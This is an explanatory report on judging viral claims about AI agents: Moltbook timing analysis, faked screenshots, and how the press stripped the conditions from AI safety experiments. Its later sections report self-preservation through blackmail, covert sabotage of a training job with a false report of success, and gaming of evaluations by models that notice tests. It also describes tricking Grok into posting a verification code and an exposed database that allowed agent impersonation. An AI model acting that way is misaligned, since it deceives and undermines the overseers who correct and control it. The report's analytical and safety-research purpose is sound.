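| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
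| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concluded from this that no viral theme had begun with a clearly autonomous account, and that the consciousness claims, religions and manifestos were probably "human performances staged through AI intermediaries".

### What irregular timing can and cannot show

An agent's posting can be uneven for many reasons even when no person prompts it. Lewis lists several, including replies to mentions, retries after the site refuses a request, a laptop that shuts down, and an owner who runs out of paid usage. The agent may also wake up and decide not to post.

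| Fully automated agent | Coefficient | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hour wake-up | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours for ten days, apart from one 44-hour outage | 1.09 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours for five days, then every half-hour for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
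| Posts every half-hour from 9:00 to 17:00, then the laptop is off until morning | 2.58 | Human-influenced |

The outage and the change to a 30-minute schedule both happened during Li's fourteen days. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but does not mention removing the outage. By the start and end times in the paper, the outage actually lasted about 68 hours, which would raise the coefficients further. Some of the 54.8% may therefore be accounts that were following the site's instructions.

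Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same statistic for the 100 most active accounts still posting in early March. Using a somewhat lower threshold of 0.7, they found 99 of them irregular but drew the opposite conclusion. Half of the gaps for one account were shorter than about a hundredth of a second, which no person could manage, so they read bursts followed by silence as a sign of software sending requests in batches. They included comments in the calculation and Li did not, so their result doesn't directly refute Li's figures, but it does show that a fully automated account can have a high coefficient.

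*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes a related case involving the researchers' own agents, which all followed a seven-step routine on a 20-minute schedule. When a session ran into a limit on the server or the site, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. The restarts would have disturbed the timing, but they only resumed a routine that was already in place.

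The method can also misclassify prompted behaviour as autonomous. If an owner wrote a persona file full of contempt for humanity and then left the agent alone, its timing would be regular and it would count as autonomous under Li's thresholds. Li acknowledges that operators could also schedule their prompts to look automatic.

Even if the categories were accurate, the finding about the six themes would be weak, because Li had timing data for the first accounts behind only four of them. If those four accounts were drawn at random from the accounts Li could classify, 84.7% of which were not autonomous, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of them was autonomous. At the 9.2% autonomous rate Li gives for the peak days before the shutdown, the chance would be 68%.

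### Other weaknesses in the paper

Li hoped that other signs of human involvement would agree with the timing, and in the version of 7 February they did, slightly. Owners with no followers on X, a possible sign of a disposable account, made up 18.3% of the owners of the most regular agents and 28.5% of the owners of the most irregular. A score for promotional or task-like writing also rose with irregularity. Both relationships disappeared in the version of 12 February, which has more data and stricter rules. Li now describes timing, content and ownership as separate dimensions of human influence, which is possible, but the simpler reading is that the timing measure has lost two of the checks that had supported it.

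The paper gives two explanations of how accounts returned after the shutdown. In one, human-run accounts returned first because somebody had to reconnect them. In the other, the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February because scheduled agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and were back before their human competitors. The two figures cover different periods, so both could be right, but the explanations contradict each other, and either outcome would have counted as confirmation. If every agent's login had been cancelled, a person had to reconnect each one, and the order of return would show which owners were paying attention that day, not who wrote the posts.

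The comparison of 87.7% with 36.9% is also out of date. Both numbers and their test statistic are the same in the earlier version, in which Li required only three posts per account and counted 36.8% of accounts as human-influenced. That share has since risen to 54.8%, so the true gap is probably smaller.

The same revision changed the verdicts on the themes. The first version reported that three themes came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account with mixed timing, and two from accounts with too little history to classify. Complex quotes this tally. The revised version, five days later, lists four themes as human-seeded, one as suggested by the site and one as mixed. The evidence on timing looks the same in both versions. Li had added a second test, based on the fall in a theme's share, and hostility to humans counts as human-seeded on that test alone.

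Li also interprets the falls in share inconsistently, attributing the drop in hostile posts to people who stopped prompting them, but the drop in the phrase "my human" to a disruption of the site's suggestions. The share of cryptocurrency posts also fell, although Li reports that promoters were among the quickest to return.

Searching for the first use of a keyword can also mislead, because the first post to mention a subject may not be one that anybody read or copied. Li's earliest consciousness post, from 19:25 UTC on 28 January, was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it too sophisticated to be spontaneous, but language models easily produce text of that kind. It appears to be the post by the agent Dominus that Lewis's data lists as "Error Correction is Everywhere". About an hour later, Dominus published a much more direct post asking whether it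 was experiencing anything or only executing instructions, and S1nth soon credited Dominus with starting an "existential spiral" of 76 comments. The later post is a likelier source of the theme, though thousands of agents with similar models and the same template could also have reached the subject on their own.

Dominus is also an awkward case for Li because that night it sent two comments 0.43 seconds apart, the second of them 601 characters long. Nobody types that fast, so software was running at least part of the account. Lewis adds that the timing of the consciousness post itself does not prove automation.

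Li acknowledges some of this, writing in the paper that the study had no set of posts whose origin was known, and in an author's note that the work was done under extreme time pressure, relied heavily on AI tools, and may contain errors.

### Where the method has gone since

The timing data are most convincing when they show something a person could not do. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected in the first ten days, almost all on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. This is good evidence of a coordinated script, and it doesn't depend on the coefficient of variation.

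Lewis goes further, arguing that sub-second timing in three agents she studied rules out human puppeteering. The timing does rule out a person at a keyboard, but somebody could still have written the persona, picked the subject, or set a script to publish a batch of generated text. Her evidence therefore leaves most of the routes in the first table open. She is more cautious about Li's measure: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential."

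Later researchers have mostly used the safer half of the idea. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a study of online markets, borrows Li's measure but treats regular timing only as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior". Others have avoided deciding whether humans or agents wrote particular posts. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some content may come from humans imitating agents and presents its results as patterns on the site. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) treats the volume of posts, including 6,384 from one account in 15 days, as consistent with substantial automation, but says it did not check whether all accounts were non-human. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) calls the site "populated exclusively by autonomous AI agents", yet attributes a daytime rise in posts to human operators starting sessions.

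Li's paper recommends testing its method on agents whose control is known in advance, but no published study appears to have done so. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by running a few dozen agents, leaving some to their schedules, prompting others by hand, recording which were which, and checking how often the coefficient classifies them correctly.

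## Fabricated and unverifiable screenshots

Li's timing test only works on posts in Moltbook's records. Most people who saw a Moltbook post saw an image of it on X, and an image doesn't prove that the post ever existed.

When someone opens a web page, a server sends text and code, and the browser draws the page from them. A screenshot keeps only the drawn image. The account name, the date and even the web address at the top of the window are part of that image, so anyone who can change the words can change those too. The image file may record when and on what device it was captured, but that doesn't show where the words came from, and many apps discard this information on upload. Marta's genuine screenshot of her gloomy butler and a forgery with the same words could have identical pixels.

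### Kinds of doubtful screenshot

People call a screenshot "fake" for several different reasons, and some of them leave much of the picture genuine.

| Kind | What is genuine | What is false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Altered page | The page, and perhaps its author | Some or all of the words |
| Invented post | At most the look of the site | The post itself |
| Impersonated account | The post, which anyone can open | The identity of whoever posted it |
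| Deleted original | Possibly everything | Any way for a reader to check |
| Staged scene | The recording, and perhaps the AI's words | The situation in which it supposedly happened |

Searching for the original exposes an altered screenshot of a real page, because the real page has different words. A search is less decisive for an invented post, since a genuine post that its owner has deleted can't be found either. How much a failed search proves depends on how often genuine posts disappear. Suppose a screenshot is equally likely to show a real post or an invented one. If 5% of real posts vanish within a few days, a failed search raises the chance that this one is invented to 95%. If 40% of real posts of this kind vanish, perhaps because embarrassed owners delete them, the chance rises only to 71%. The 5% and 40% are made up, but 40% could be realistic for a post that has just drawn thousands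 of angry replies.

With an impersonated account or a staged scene, the search succeeds and the reader can still come away with the wrong story.

### Three screenshots about private communication

Some of the most alarming screenshots from Moltbook's first weekend showed agents discussing how to talk to one another without humans reading along. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, looked into the three most viral ones. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook* quotes his finding that two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that doesn't exist.

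Owners claim their agents from a social media account, so Stewart could see that these two had a commercial interest in the subject. People who worry or get excited about agents needing private channels are potential customers for a private channel. Coincidence is unlikely, because even if one Moltbook owner in ten sold such an app, which seems far too many, the chance that two randomly chosen posts both came from such owners would be 1%.

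The owners' business could be connected to these posts in more than one way, though. The owners may have dictated the text. Or they may never have mentioned Moltbook, and their agents may have picked up the subject from working on the app every day, as Luo and colleagues found that agents do with their owners' interests. Or the agents, like many others, may have written the posts for unrelated reasons, and the owners then promoted the ones that suited their product. In that case, the marketing would explain why the screenshots went viral, but not why the posts existed. Stewart's check does not show which of these happened, and his conclusion allows for more than one of them. He told The Verge that some of the viral posts seemed to have been written, or at least directed, by humans (Field, 2026, *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*).

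Stewart's findings support calling only the third screenshot a fabrication. It is hard to rule out completely that the post was deleted, especially since any visitor could rewrite the site's database until 1 February. An invented post is still the simplest explanation, because making one takes minutes and requires no tampering.

News reports differed in how much of Stewart's findings they kept. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports, as Stewart did, that two screenshots had a commercial link and one had no corresponding post. 9to5Mac quotes Stewart accurately but introduces the quotation by saying that he had found the widely cited posts to be fake. It adds that Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who had been probing the site, agreed, but O'Reilly told The Verge that he had suspected as much and had not yet done any analysis.

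Stewart's post also began with the broader claim that a lot of the Moltbook material was fake. Three screenshots are too few to support that, and he had picked them because they were popular. They were still the right ones to examine for deciding whether to believe the images going round that weekend. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* more carefully describes the viral posts as fabricated, promotional or impossible to verify independently.

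Stewart told Field that scheming is real and could become more common, but that Moltbook was not "a very clean experiment" for observing it, because people can direct their agents with prompts.

Kahn argues that even if agents wrote the two real posts unasked, this wouldn't amount to a conspiracy. Language models learn mostly from human writing, which includes a lot of science fiction about robots and many Reddit users asking to continue a conversation in private. It probably also includes press coverage of a 2017 Facebook experiment in which negotiating bots drifted into their own shorthand. A model writing a plausible post for a forum of bots may well ask for a private channel, and other agents then read that post and write similar ones.

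This explains the words in the posts well, and it would apply equally to a post with no commercial link. It is less reassuring about what agents might do. Kahn also points out that OpenClaw agents can operate software on their owners' computers, so an agent that only imitates a plotter could still do damage.

### A verified account for Grok

Reading the original post on Moltbook would not have shown that O'Reilly controlled the account he had named Grok-1. Owners claim their agents by posting on X, where Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account that replies to people who write to it. According to Field, O'Reilly tricked Grok into posting the code that Moltbook had given him, and Moltbook then verified his account.

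Moltbook's procedure assumes that whoever can make an X account publish a code must own that account. This is reasonable for most people but fails for a bot that writes replies on request. Anyone who saw an alarming post from Grok-1 could have found the original, confirmed the wording and traced the account to the real Grok on X, and still have been wrong about who was posting.

### The open database

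Impersonating Grok took some ingenuity, but O'Reilly also found an easier way to impersonate every other agent on the site. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made that method public.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database host. A website that uses Supabase can safely give each visitor's browser a publishable key if the database has rules about which rows a visitor may read or change, a feature called Row Level Security. Business Today's *Moltbook left its production database open, exposing millions of AI agent records* (2026) reports, from Wiz's findings, that Moltbook had not turned this feature on. Anyone who found the publishable key in the site's code could therefore read everything, including every agent's secret key. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* adds that 404 Media independently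 confirmed the exposure and, with O'Reilly's permission, demonstrated it.

An outsider who copied an agent's secret key could post on Moltbook under that agent's name, and even the owner could tell only by comparing the agent's page with the log on their own machine.

O'Reilly and Wiz both found the security hole within days of Moltbook's launch, so other people could have found it too, but this doesn't show that anyone forged a particular post. Copied keys should have stopped working when Moltbook cancelled every agent's login, but the best-known screenshots were already circulating by then.

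O'Reilly told Field that it was "close to impossible to measure" how many of the viral posts were written by people, because the posts arrive through the API. This also makes sceptics' claims hard to verify. *MIT Technology Review*, in the passage that Schneier on Security reproduces, presents it as fact that people posing as bots posted many of the viral comments. That may be right, but Moltbook's own records cannot confirm who wrote them.

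### Faked output and a real leak

People shared fabricated screenshots of AI output before Moltbook existed. In May 2024, when Google was adding AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, to the top of its search results, people shared fake ones alongside real ones. A real one had recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, so readers could no longer reject a screenshot just because its advice was absurd. Repeating the search was also a poor test, because the same question can produce a different summary the next time, or none.

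A similar fake involved Claude. A viral post on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a user, with a message that read "Banned and reported to authorities". Anthropic denied it in BleepingComputer's news report *Anthropic*, whose headline describes the message as not real. The denial is fairly strong evidence because Anthropic knows what notices it shows users, though it also had an obvious reason to want the story gone. Even a genuine notice would have been weak evidence about Claude. Ban notices come from the company, so it would have revealed something about Anthropic's policy but little about what the model does on its own.

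Sudden bans do happen. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* describes a complaint by Pato Molina, chief technology officer of the Argentine payments company Belo, that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the firm's Claude accounts for no apparent reason. Anthropic cited policy violations without naming them, and later restored access because the suspension had been a false positive. Molina's complaint went viral, as the faked ban did, but it came with a name, an employer and a reversal by Anthropic. His experience doesn't make the faked message genuine, and Anthropic's denial of that message is no reason to doubt him.

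People also mistake real events for hoaxes. On 31 March 2026 CNBC reported that the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had leaked. The next day, April Fools' Day, a post on X claimed that the leak had been a prank, complete with a fake repository, 44 fake feature flags and invented codenames. These precise details made the claim convincing, but Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026) found it false. Anthropic had acknowledged a packaging mistake in a release, which it blamed on human error. GitHub had also published the company's request to take copies down on copyright grounds, which Anthropic would have had little reason to make if the leak were a prank.

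### A staged job interview

On 12 October 2026, the comedian Graham, who runs the YouTube channel Graham Dot Zip, posted a video called "I Sent an AI to My Job Interview. So Did the Company." In it, an AI avatar named Pat interviews him for a marketing job at a company called Brightwell Home, and he brings his own avatar, Victor, to speak for him. Victor describes Graham, a coordinator who looks after calendars, as a manager with four staff. It also offers to accept $60,000, although Graham wants at least $140,000 and Pat's range starts at $85,000. When Graham leaves the room, the avatars arrange a second interview without asking him. They then spend more than a minute saying goodbye because each keeps replying to the other, according to Upworthy's *Man sets up a 'job interview' with two AI avatars*. TVOvermind's *Man’s Clever Trick After Realizing His Job Interviewer Was AI Sparks Fears*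 reported just under four million views.

A video showed an AI recruiter interviewing an AI agent that represented a job applicant, but there was no job. Lead Stories' *Video Of AI Recruiter Job Interview With AI Agent Representing Applicant* (2026), published six days after the video, quotes the creator's description of his videos as "staged, but not scripted". In another of his videos, he tells an AI interviewer the plot of *The Lion King* as his career history. Mad.gr's Greek article about that video, *Κωμικός χρησιμοποίησε την πλοκή του «The Lion King» σε συνέντευξη*, takes that description to mean that the AI improvises every answer.

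If so, the words are probably genuine model output, and the situation around them is false. The video would then be evidence that an avatar in Victor's position can exaggerate and undersell its client at least once. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many conversations Graham recorded. The video is not evidence for the startling part of the story, that a real employer's system would accept a stand-in for the applicant. If Graham set up Pat as well as Victor, he decided himself that the stand-in would be accepted.

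Several outlets retold the scene as if an employer had been involved. The Ukrainian site 24tv.ua's *Блогер відправив ШІ-аватара на співбесіду, яку проводив інший бот* credits the story to TechRadar, describes Graham as testing a company that screens applicants with algorithms, and ends with advice to companies that recruit this way. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Poslali byste za sebe na pohovor AI?* calls the video mainly entertainment, yet concludes that the firm came away with distorted information about a candidate. It also reports that Graham had told Victor not to lie about his salary expectations or his qualifications, but Victor lied about both. SMARTmania argues from this that an agent that can't hold to a salary demand shouldn't haggle over a car or rent. That may be sensible advice, but one improvised sketch is weak evidence for it. IBTimes UK's *Bots Interviewing Bots* calls the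 clip an apparent parody in the text, but its headline presents the clip as exposing flaws in how employers hire.

Upworthy and TVOvermind tell readers plainly that the interview wasn't real, then add that it is close to reality. That claim has some support. IBTimes UK cites a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, in which more than half of the employers already used structured AI interviews. Graham's video adds no evidence beyond the survey.

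Lead Stories' *How We Work* explains that the site checks satire only when significant numbers of people seem to believe it, so its editors presumably thought many viewers believed the interview was real. The site also rarely publishes a check just to confirm that something is true. It covered the Claude Code leak because somebody had falsely called it a prank. Using the site's verdicts to estimate the share of strange AI stories that are fake would therefore give much too high a figure, since most of the true ones never get a verdict.

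## How news reports drop the conditions of an experiment

Researchers who test an AI model in a laboratory usually describe the setup, give the number of runs and list their doubts, which a Moltbook screenshot leaves out. Reporters could copy these details, but many never reach the public because nearly everyone who retells a result shortens it.

### What retelling does to a message

Researchers study this process with diffusion chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game in which each person passes on their own version of the information they received. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) used this method to follow information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. They tracked the content of the message separately from its signal, roughly the impression of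 risk it gave. The content gradually disappeared along the chain, while the impression of risk persisted and grew because people influenced one another's judgement. In computer simulations of the same mechanism, small biases became more extreme even when the original message contradicted people's existing beliefs about the risk.

Unlike the people in these chains, a reporter can open the original paper. In an invented example, a paper contains four details a reader needs: the setup, the rate, the fact that the situation was simulated, and the authors' own doubts. Each retelling has an 80% chance of keeping each detail. After a summary, a news story and a rewrite of that story, any one detail has a 51% chance of surviving (0.8³), and all four have only a 7% chance. If the last writer works from the paper instead of the news story, the chance of keeping all four rises to 41%. Real details aren't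 lost independently, since a careful writer keeps several and a careless one may keep none, so complete accounts and completely bare ones are both more common than this calculation implies.

Many people read only the headline, which is the shortest version of a story. An experiment's conditions are the easiest part to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. Shortening "AI threatens blackmail in a constructed test" to "AI threatens blackmail" can make it sound as if the threat happened outside a test.

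### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory reported the experiment that Kahn mentions, in which they trained chatbots to negotiate. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) says that the bots became successful dealmakers, but that the researchers realised they had to tweak the model because the bots were drifting into a language of their own. The headline was already more dramatic than the article, which describes nobody as frightened.

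The story came back at the end of July. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that on Monday 31 July several publications called the programs "creepy", *The Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian broadcaster Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency". Another headline, listed in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017), said Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug.

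Besides dropping conditions, the retellings changed "tweak" to "pull the plug" and added a panic. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, pointed out that the reports gave too little sign that this was a research project and not a feature for Facebook's users, or that bots had invented languages before.

Dhruv Batra, one of the project's main researchers, replied that same Monday in a Facebook post, which Netimperative quotes at length. He wrote that agents trying to solve a task often find unintuitive ways to maximise reward, the score that training pushes them to increase. If a negotiating bot is scored on the deal, the score does not reward readable English. The researchers then change the settings and train again. Batra wrote that if this counted as shutting down AI, every AI researcher would be doing it "every time they kill a job on a machine".

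Batra had an obvious interest in calming the scare, but his account agrees with the World Economic Forum's June article, which appeared before the scare began. The shutdown version persisted anyway, and in July 2021 Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* was still responding to posts that repeated it beside pictures of sinister robots.

### The drone and its operator

In May 2023, a US Air Force colonel spoke about AI at a Royal Aeronautical Society defence conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater summarised his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. They wrote that "one simulated test saw" an AI-enabled drone sent to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. In their account, the AI had been trained to treat destroying the missiles as the preferred outcome, concluded that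 the human's no-go decisions were interfering with its mission, and attacked the operator.

Other outlets then reported that the Air Force had run this simulation. The colonel later called it a thought experiment.

In this case reporters kept the word "simulated", but it could mean several things. A simulated test can be a program in which a trained system makes its own choices, an exercise in which officers play the parts, or a description of what such a system might do. Only the program could have produced the attack as a finding, because in the other two a person decides what the drone does. The widely quoted sentences include no software name or number of runs, though a reader could easily take them for a summary of results. Checking the written source would not have helped much, because it was already ambiguous. A reporter would have had to ask the colonel directly who ran the test.

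As a thought experiment, the story still makes a reasonable point, much the same as Batra's. If a system scores points only for destroyed missile sites, a person who vetoes a strike keeps it from scoring, so the designer has chosen a bad score. The story can't show how likely a trained drone would be to discover this, or what it would do next. One blogger who reposted Robinson and Bridgewater's passage called it "Predictable (even if unintended) consequences of AI", probably without knowing that the story was only a prediction.

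### Anthropic's blackmail test

Unlike the test in the drone story, Anthropic's blackmail test happened. Anthropic described it in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a long report on how it had tested the model, published with the model in May 2025.

The testers told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, they also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often responded by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

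The testers also varied what the emails implied about the replacement system. The famous figure, blackmail attempts in 84% of runs, comes from the milder version, in which the replacement shared Claude's values and was more capable. Claude attempted blackmail more often when the replacement did not share its values.

Anthropic stated the main limitation in the next paragraph. Claude strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers had designed the scenario to leave it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic added that such behaviour was hard to elicit, that the model acted openly when it did occur, and that it did not seem to affect the model's behaviour in more ordinary circumstances. The card also reports that earlier models had blackmailed in a noticeable share of runs, but that Claude Opus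 4 did so more often.

A month later Anthropic published a larger study with models from several companies. Fortune (2025) reported the rates for five of the models, and The Decoder noted that Claude's 96% came from a text-only version of the test.

| Model | Test | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | System card, replacement shares its values | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Multi-company study | 96% |
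| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multi-company study | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | Multi-company study | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | Multi-company study | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Multi-company study | 79% |

### How the press retold the test

Some early coverage included the conditions. On 23 May, Fortune (2025) reported that the testers had constructed the scenario to leave the model only two real options and had prompted it to think about long-term consequences.

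Some headlines left out conditions that the articles included. The text of eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* mentions a fictional engineer and "simulated" attempts, but the headline reads like news of an event. PC Gamer cautioned in its article that the 84% figure needs context, but put the figure in the headline without any. The same headline also describes Claude in general as engaging in strategic deception more than any other frontier model. That finding came from Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic had hired, and concerned an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved partway through development. Anthropic reported that this snapshot had a severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts, and that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the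 finished model, but believed the problem was now roughly in line with other models.

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has the most defensible of the three headlines, since one constructed test can demonstrate an ability. The article says the emails were fictional but describes them as being about the model's creators, so a reader could easily picture an Anthropic engineer receiving the threat. In the system card, the model acts as an assistant at an invented company.

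News reports on the multi-company study left out details in much the same way. VentureBeat printed the threat in full, with the names of the executive's wife and colleagues, and wrote that Claude had sent "a chilling message to the executive". The executive was fictional. The Decoder wrote that the model acted on its own, without anyone prompting it to be malicious. Nobody had asked for blackmail, but in the system card's version of the experiment, the prompt told the model to think about its goals.

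Even an accurate "84%" is easy to misread, because it is the rate of blackmail in one situation. In Anthropic's test, Claude learned that it would be replaced, had compromising information about the person responsible, and had no honest way to object. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one email session in ten million puts an agent in that situation. If the agent then resorts to blackmail 84% of the time, the rate over all sessions is about one in 12 million. Anthropic measured only the 84%. No laboratory test can measure how often the situation arises, because that depends on how companies use their agents.

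### Can a constructed test reveal a real tendency?

Sceptics dismiss the blackmail test as made for headlines, and its design gives them several reasons. The testers planted the affair, reminded the model of its goals, and removed every option that would have led to an undramatic result. Testers can also select scenarios, just as people select screenshots. If a team tries fifty situations and writes up the two most dramatic, readers don't know how many it tried.

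For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented new situations in which an agent might do harm, ran recent models through them with an auditing tool, and read the transcripts. They caution that the search was "deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures" and that the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were working with. They still regard the results as early warnings of failures that developers should look for before giving agents more authority. They think a test result is more worrying if something similar could plausibly happen in real use and if the model behaves the same way outside a test.

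The researchers' own results suggest that people who write a scenario can't get whatever behavior they want from it. In one scenario, an AI laboratory is about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and an agent that has objected to the plan has access to the training job. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced the crucial data with zeros and reported that everything had gone to plan. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Several of those ten often blocked or changed the job without permission, but told the team.

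All twelve models were tested in the same scenario, so the scenario alone can't explain the difference. Lynch and colleagues had refined it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the other models' low rates are hard to interpret. A slightly different setup might have led them to interfere more often. But that explanation doesn't work for Claude Opus 4.5, which also never interfered covertly. With only twenty runs per model, Gemini's 55% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%.

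Anthropic's later attempts to train the behaviour out of its models also suggest that the test measured something broader than how a model reacts to one script about an affair. *Teaching Claude why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on examples of models resisting temptation in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also spelled out the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement from a small set of conversations in which the model advised people on moral dilemmas, although those conversations looked little like the test.

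A model can also learn to pass a test without learning to behave well in other situations. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on invented scenarios of this kind, but that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The hardest problem is that a model may notice that it is in a test. Anthropic declined to publish full results for the blackmail test and its two companions in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, because the model often wrote that it seemed to be under evaluation. Anthropic would have treated a poor result as a cause for concern, but did not think a good one would give much assurance. That seems right, though even a poor result could come from a model that recognises the scenario as fiction and acts out its part. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it suspected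 a test in 12 runs and cheated covertly in 7 of them, compared with 4 of the 8 runs in which it voiced no suspicion. These are too few runs to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour.

### When the good news loses its conditions

*Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 Anthropic post, doesn't repeat in its main text the Haiku card's warning that the company distrusted the model's good result. The post says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the evaluation and never engaged in blackmail. The Haiku card had reported an "almost perfect" rate on an expanded set of scenarios, with a handful of bad cases that might have been misunderstandings. The two statements may refer to different versions of the test, but someone who read only the post would take the perfect score as much stronger evidence than Anthropic had.

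heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* went a step further and reported that the problem was now considered solved. Anthropic had written in the same post that fully aligning highly intelligent models "is still an unsolved problem", and that its methods could not yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action by Claude. The rest of heise's headline promised to explain why Claude had blackmailed software developers, so the fictional engineer had also become several apparently real ones.

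The cause was also simplified, by Anthropic itself. heise quotes a post on X in which Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. In its longer article, Anthropic attributed the behaviour largely to the model before safety training, and to safety training that failed to discourage it because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools.

### Ars Technica's invented quotations

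In February 2026, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica covered an incident that happened outside the laboratory. An AI agent had published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Lynch and colleagues cite the incident as a real-world warning sign. They summarize it in one sentence, describing the agent as autonomous and wanting to coerce the maintainer, without mentioning its operator.

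The Ars Technica article had a different problem. It was published on Friday 13 February and contained quotations that Shambaugh had never spoken or written. According to Futurism, he pointed this out himself. Two days later the site replaced the article with an editor's note.

404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes a note in which Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, wrote that the article had contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" attributed to a source who had not said them. He called this a serious failure of the site's standards, because direct quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said". TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* adds that the article had broken the site's rule that AI-generated material must be clearly labelled. Fisher apologised, and Ars Technica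 later dismissed the reporter.

An invented quotation does the same damage as a fabricated screenshot and is harder for readers to notice. Readers can search for the page shown in a screenshot, but an interview usually leaves nothing public to compare with the printed words. In this case the person quoted was reachable and already following the coverage. If the tool had invented words for the agent instead, only the agent's operator and anyone who checked its published text could have objected.

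The retraction can mislead people too. Someone who hears only that Ars Technica withdrew its story about an AI agent's attack on a programmer might conclude that the attack never happened. In the note, Fisher withdrew the quotations and apologised for the article that contained them, but gave no reason to doubt that the agent's post existed and did not settle how much of the post was the agent's own idea.

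## Why an alarming post reaches more people than its correction

People who read the Ars Technica article on the Friday it came out had little reason to go back on the Sunday, when the editor's note replaced it. Most corrections have this problem because they arrive after the story, often from a different source, when many of the readers who need them have moved on.

### How the original gains its reach

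An alarming post can spread widely because somebody famous shares it, because it is new or frightening, because a platform ranks it highly, or because somebody earns money from the attention.

The best-known evidence is about novelty. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared how far true and false claims travelled on Twitter (now X), using claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The researchers collected replies that linked to one of the organisations' websites, found the tweet each reply was answering, and followed its retweets. Software extracted the words from claims inside images. The resulting data covered 2006 to 2017 and contained about 126,000 cascades, or unbroken chains of retweets from a single tweet, involving about three million people.

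The largest 1% of retweet chains for false claims routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while those for true claims rarely reached more than 1,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Famous accounts don't explain the difference, because the people who spread false claims tended to have fewer followers and were less often verified. With such differences held constant, a false claim was still 70% more likely than a true one to be retweeted.

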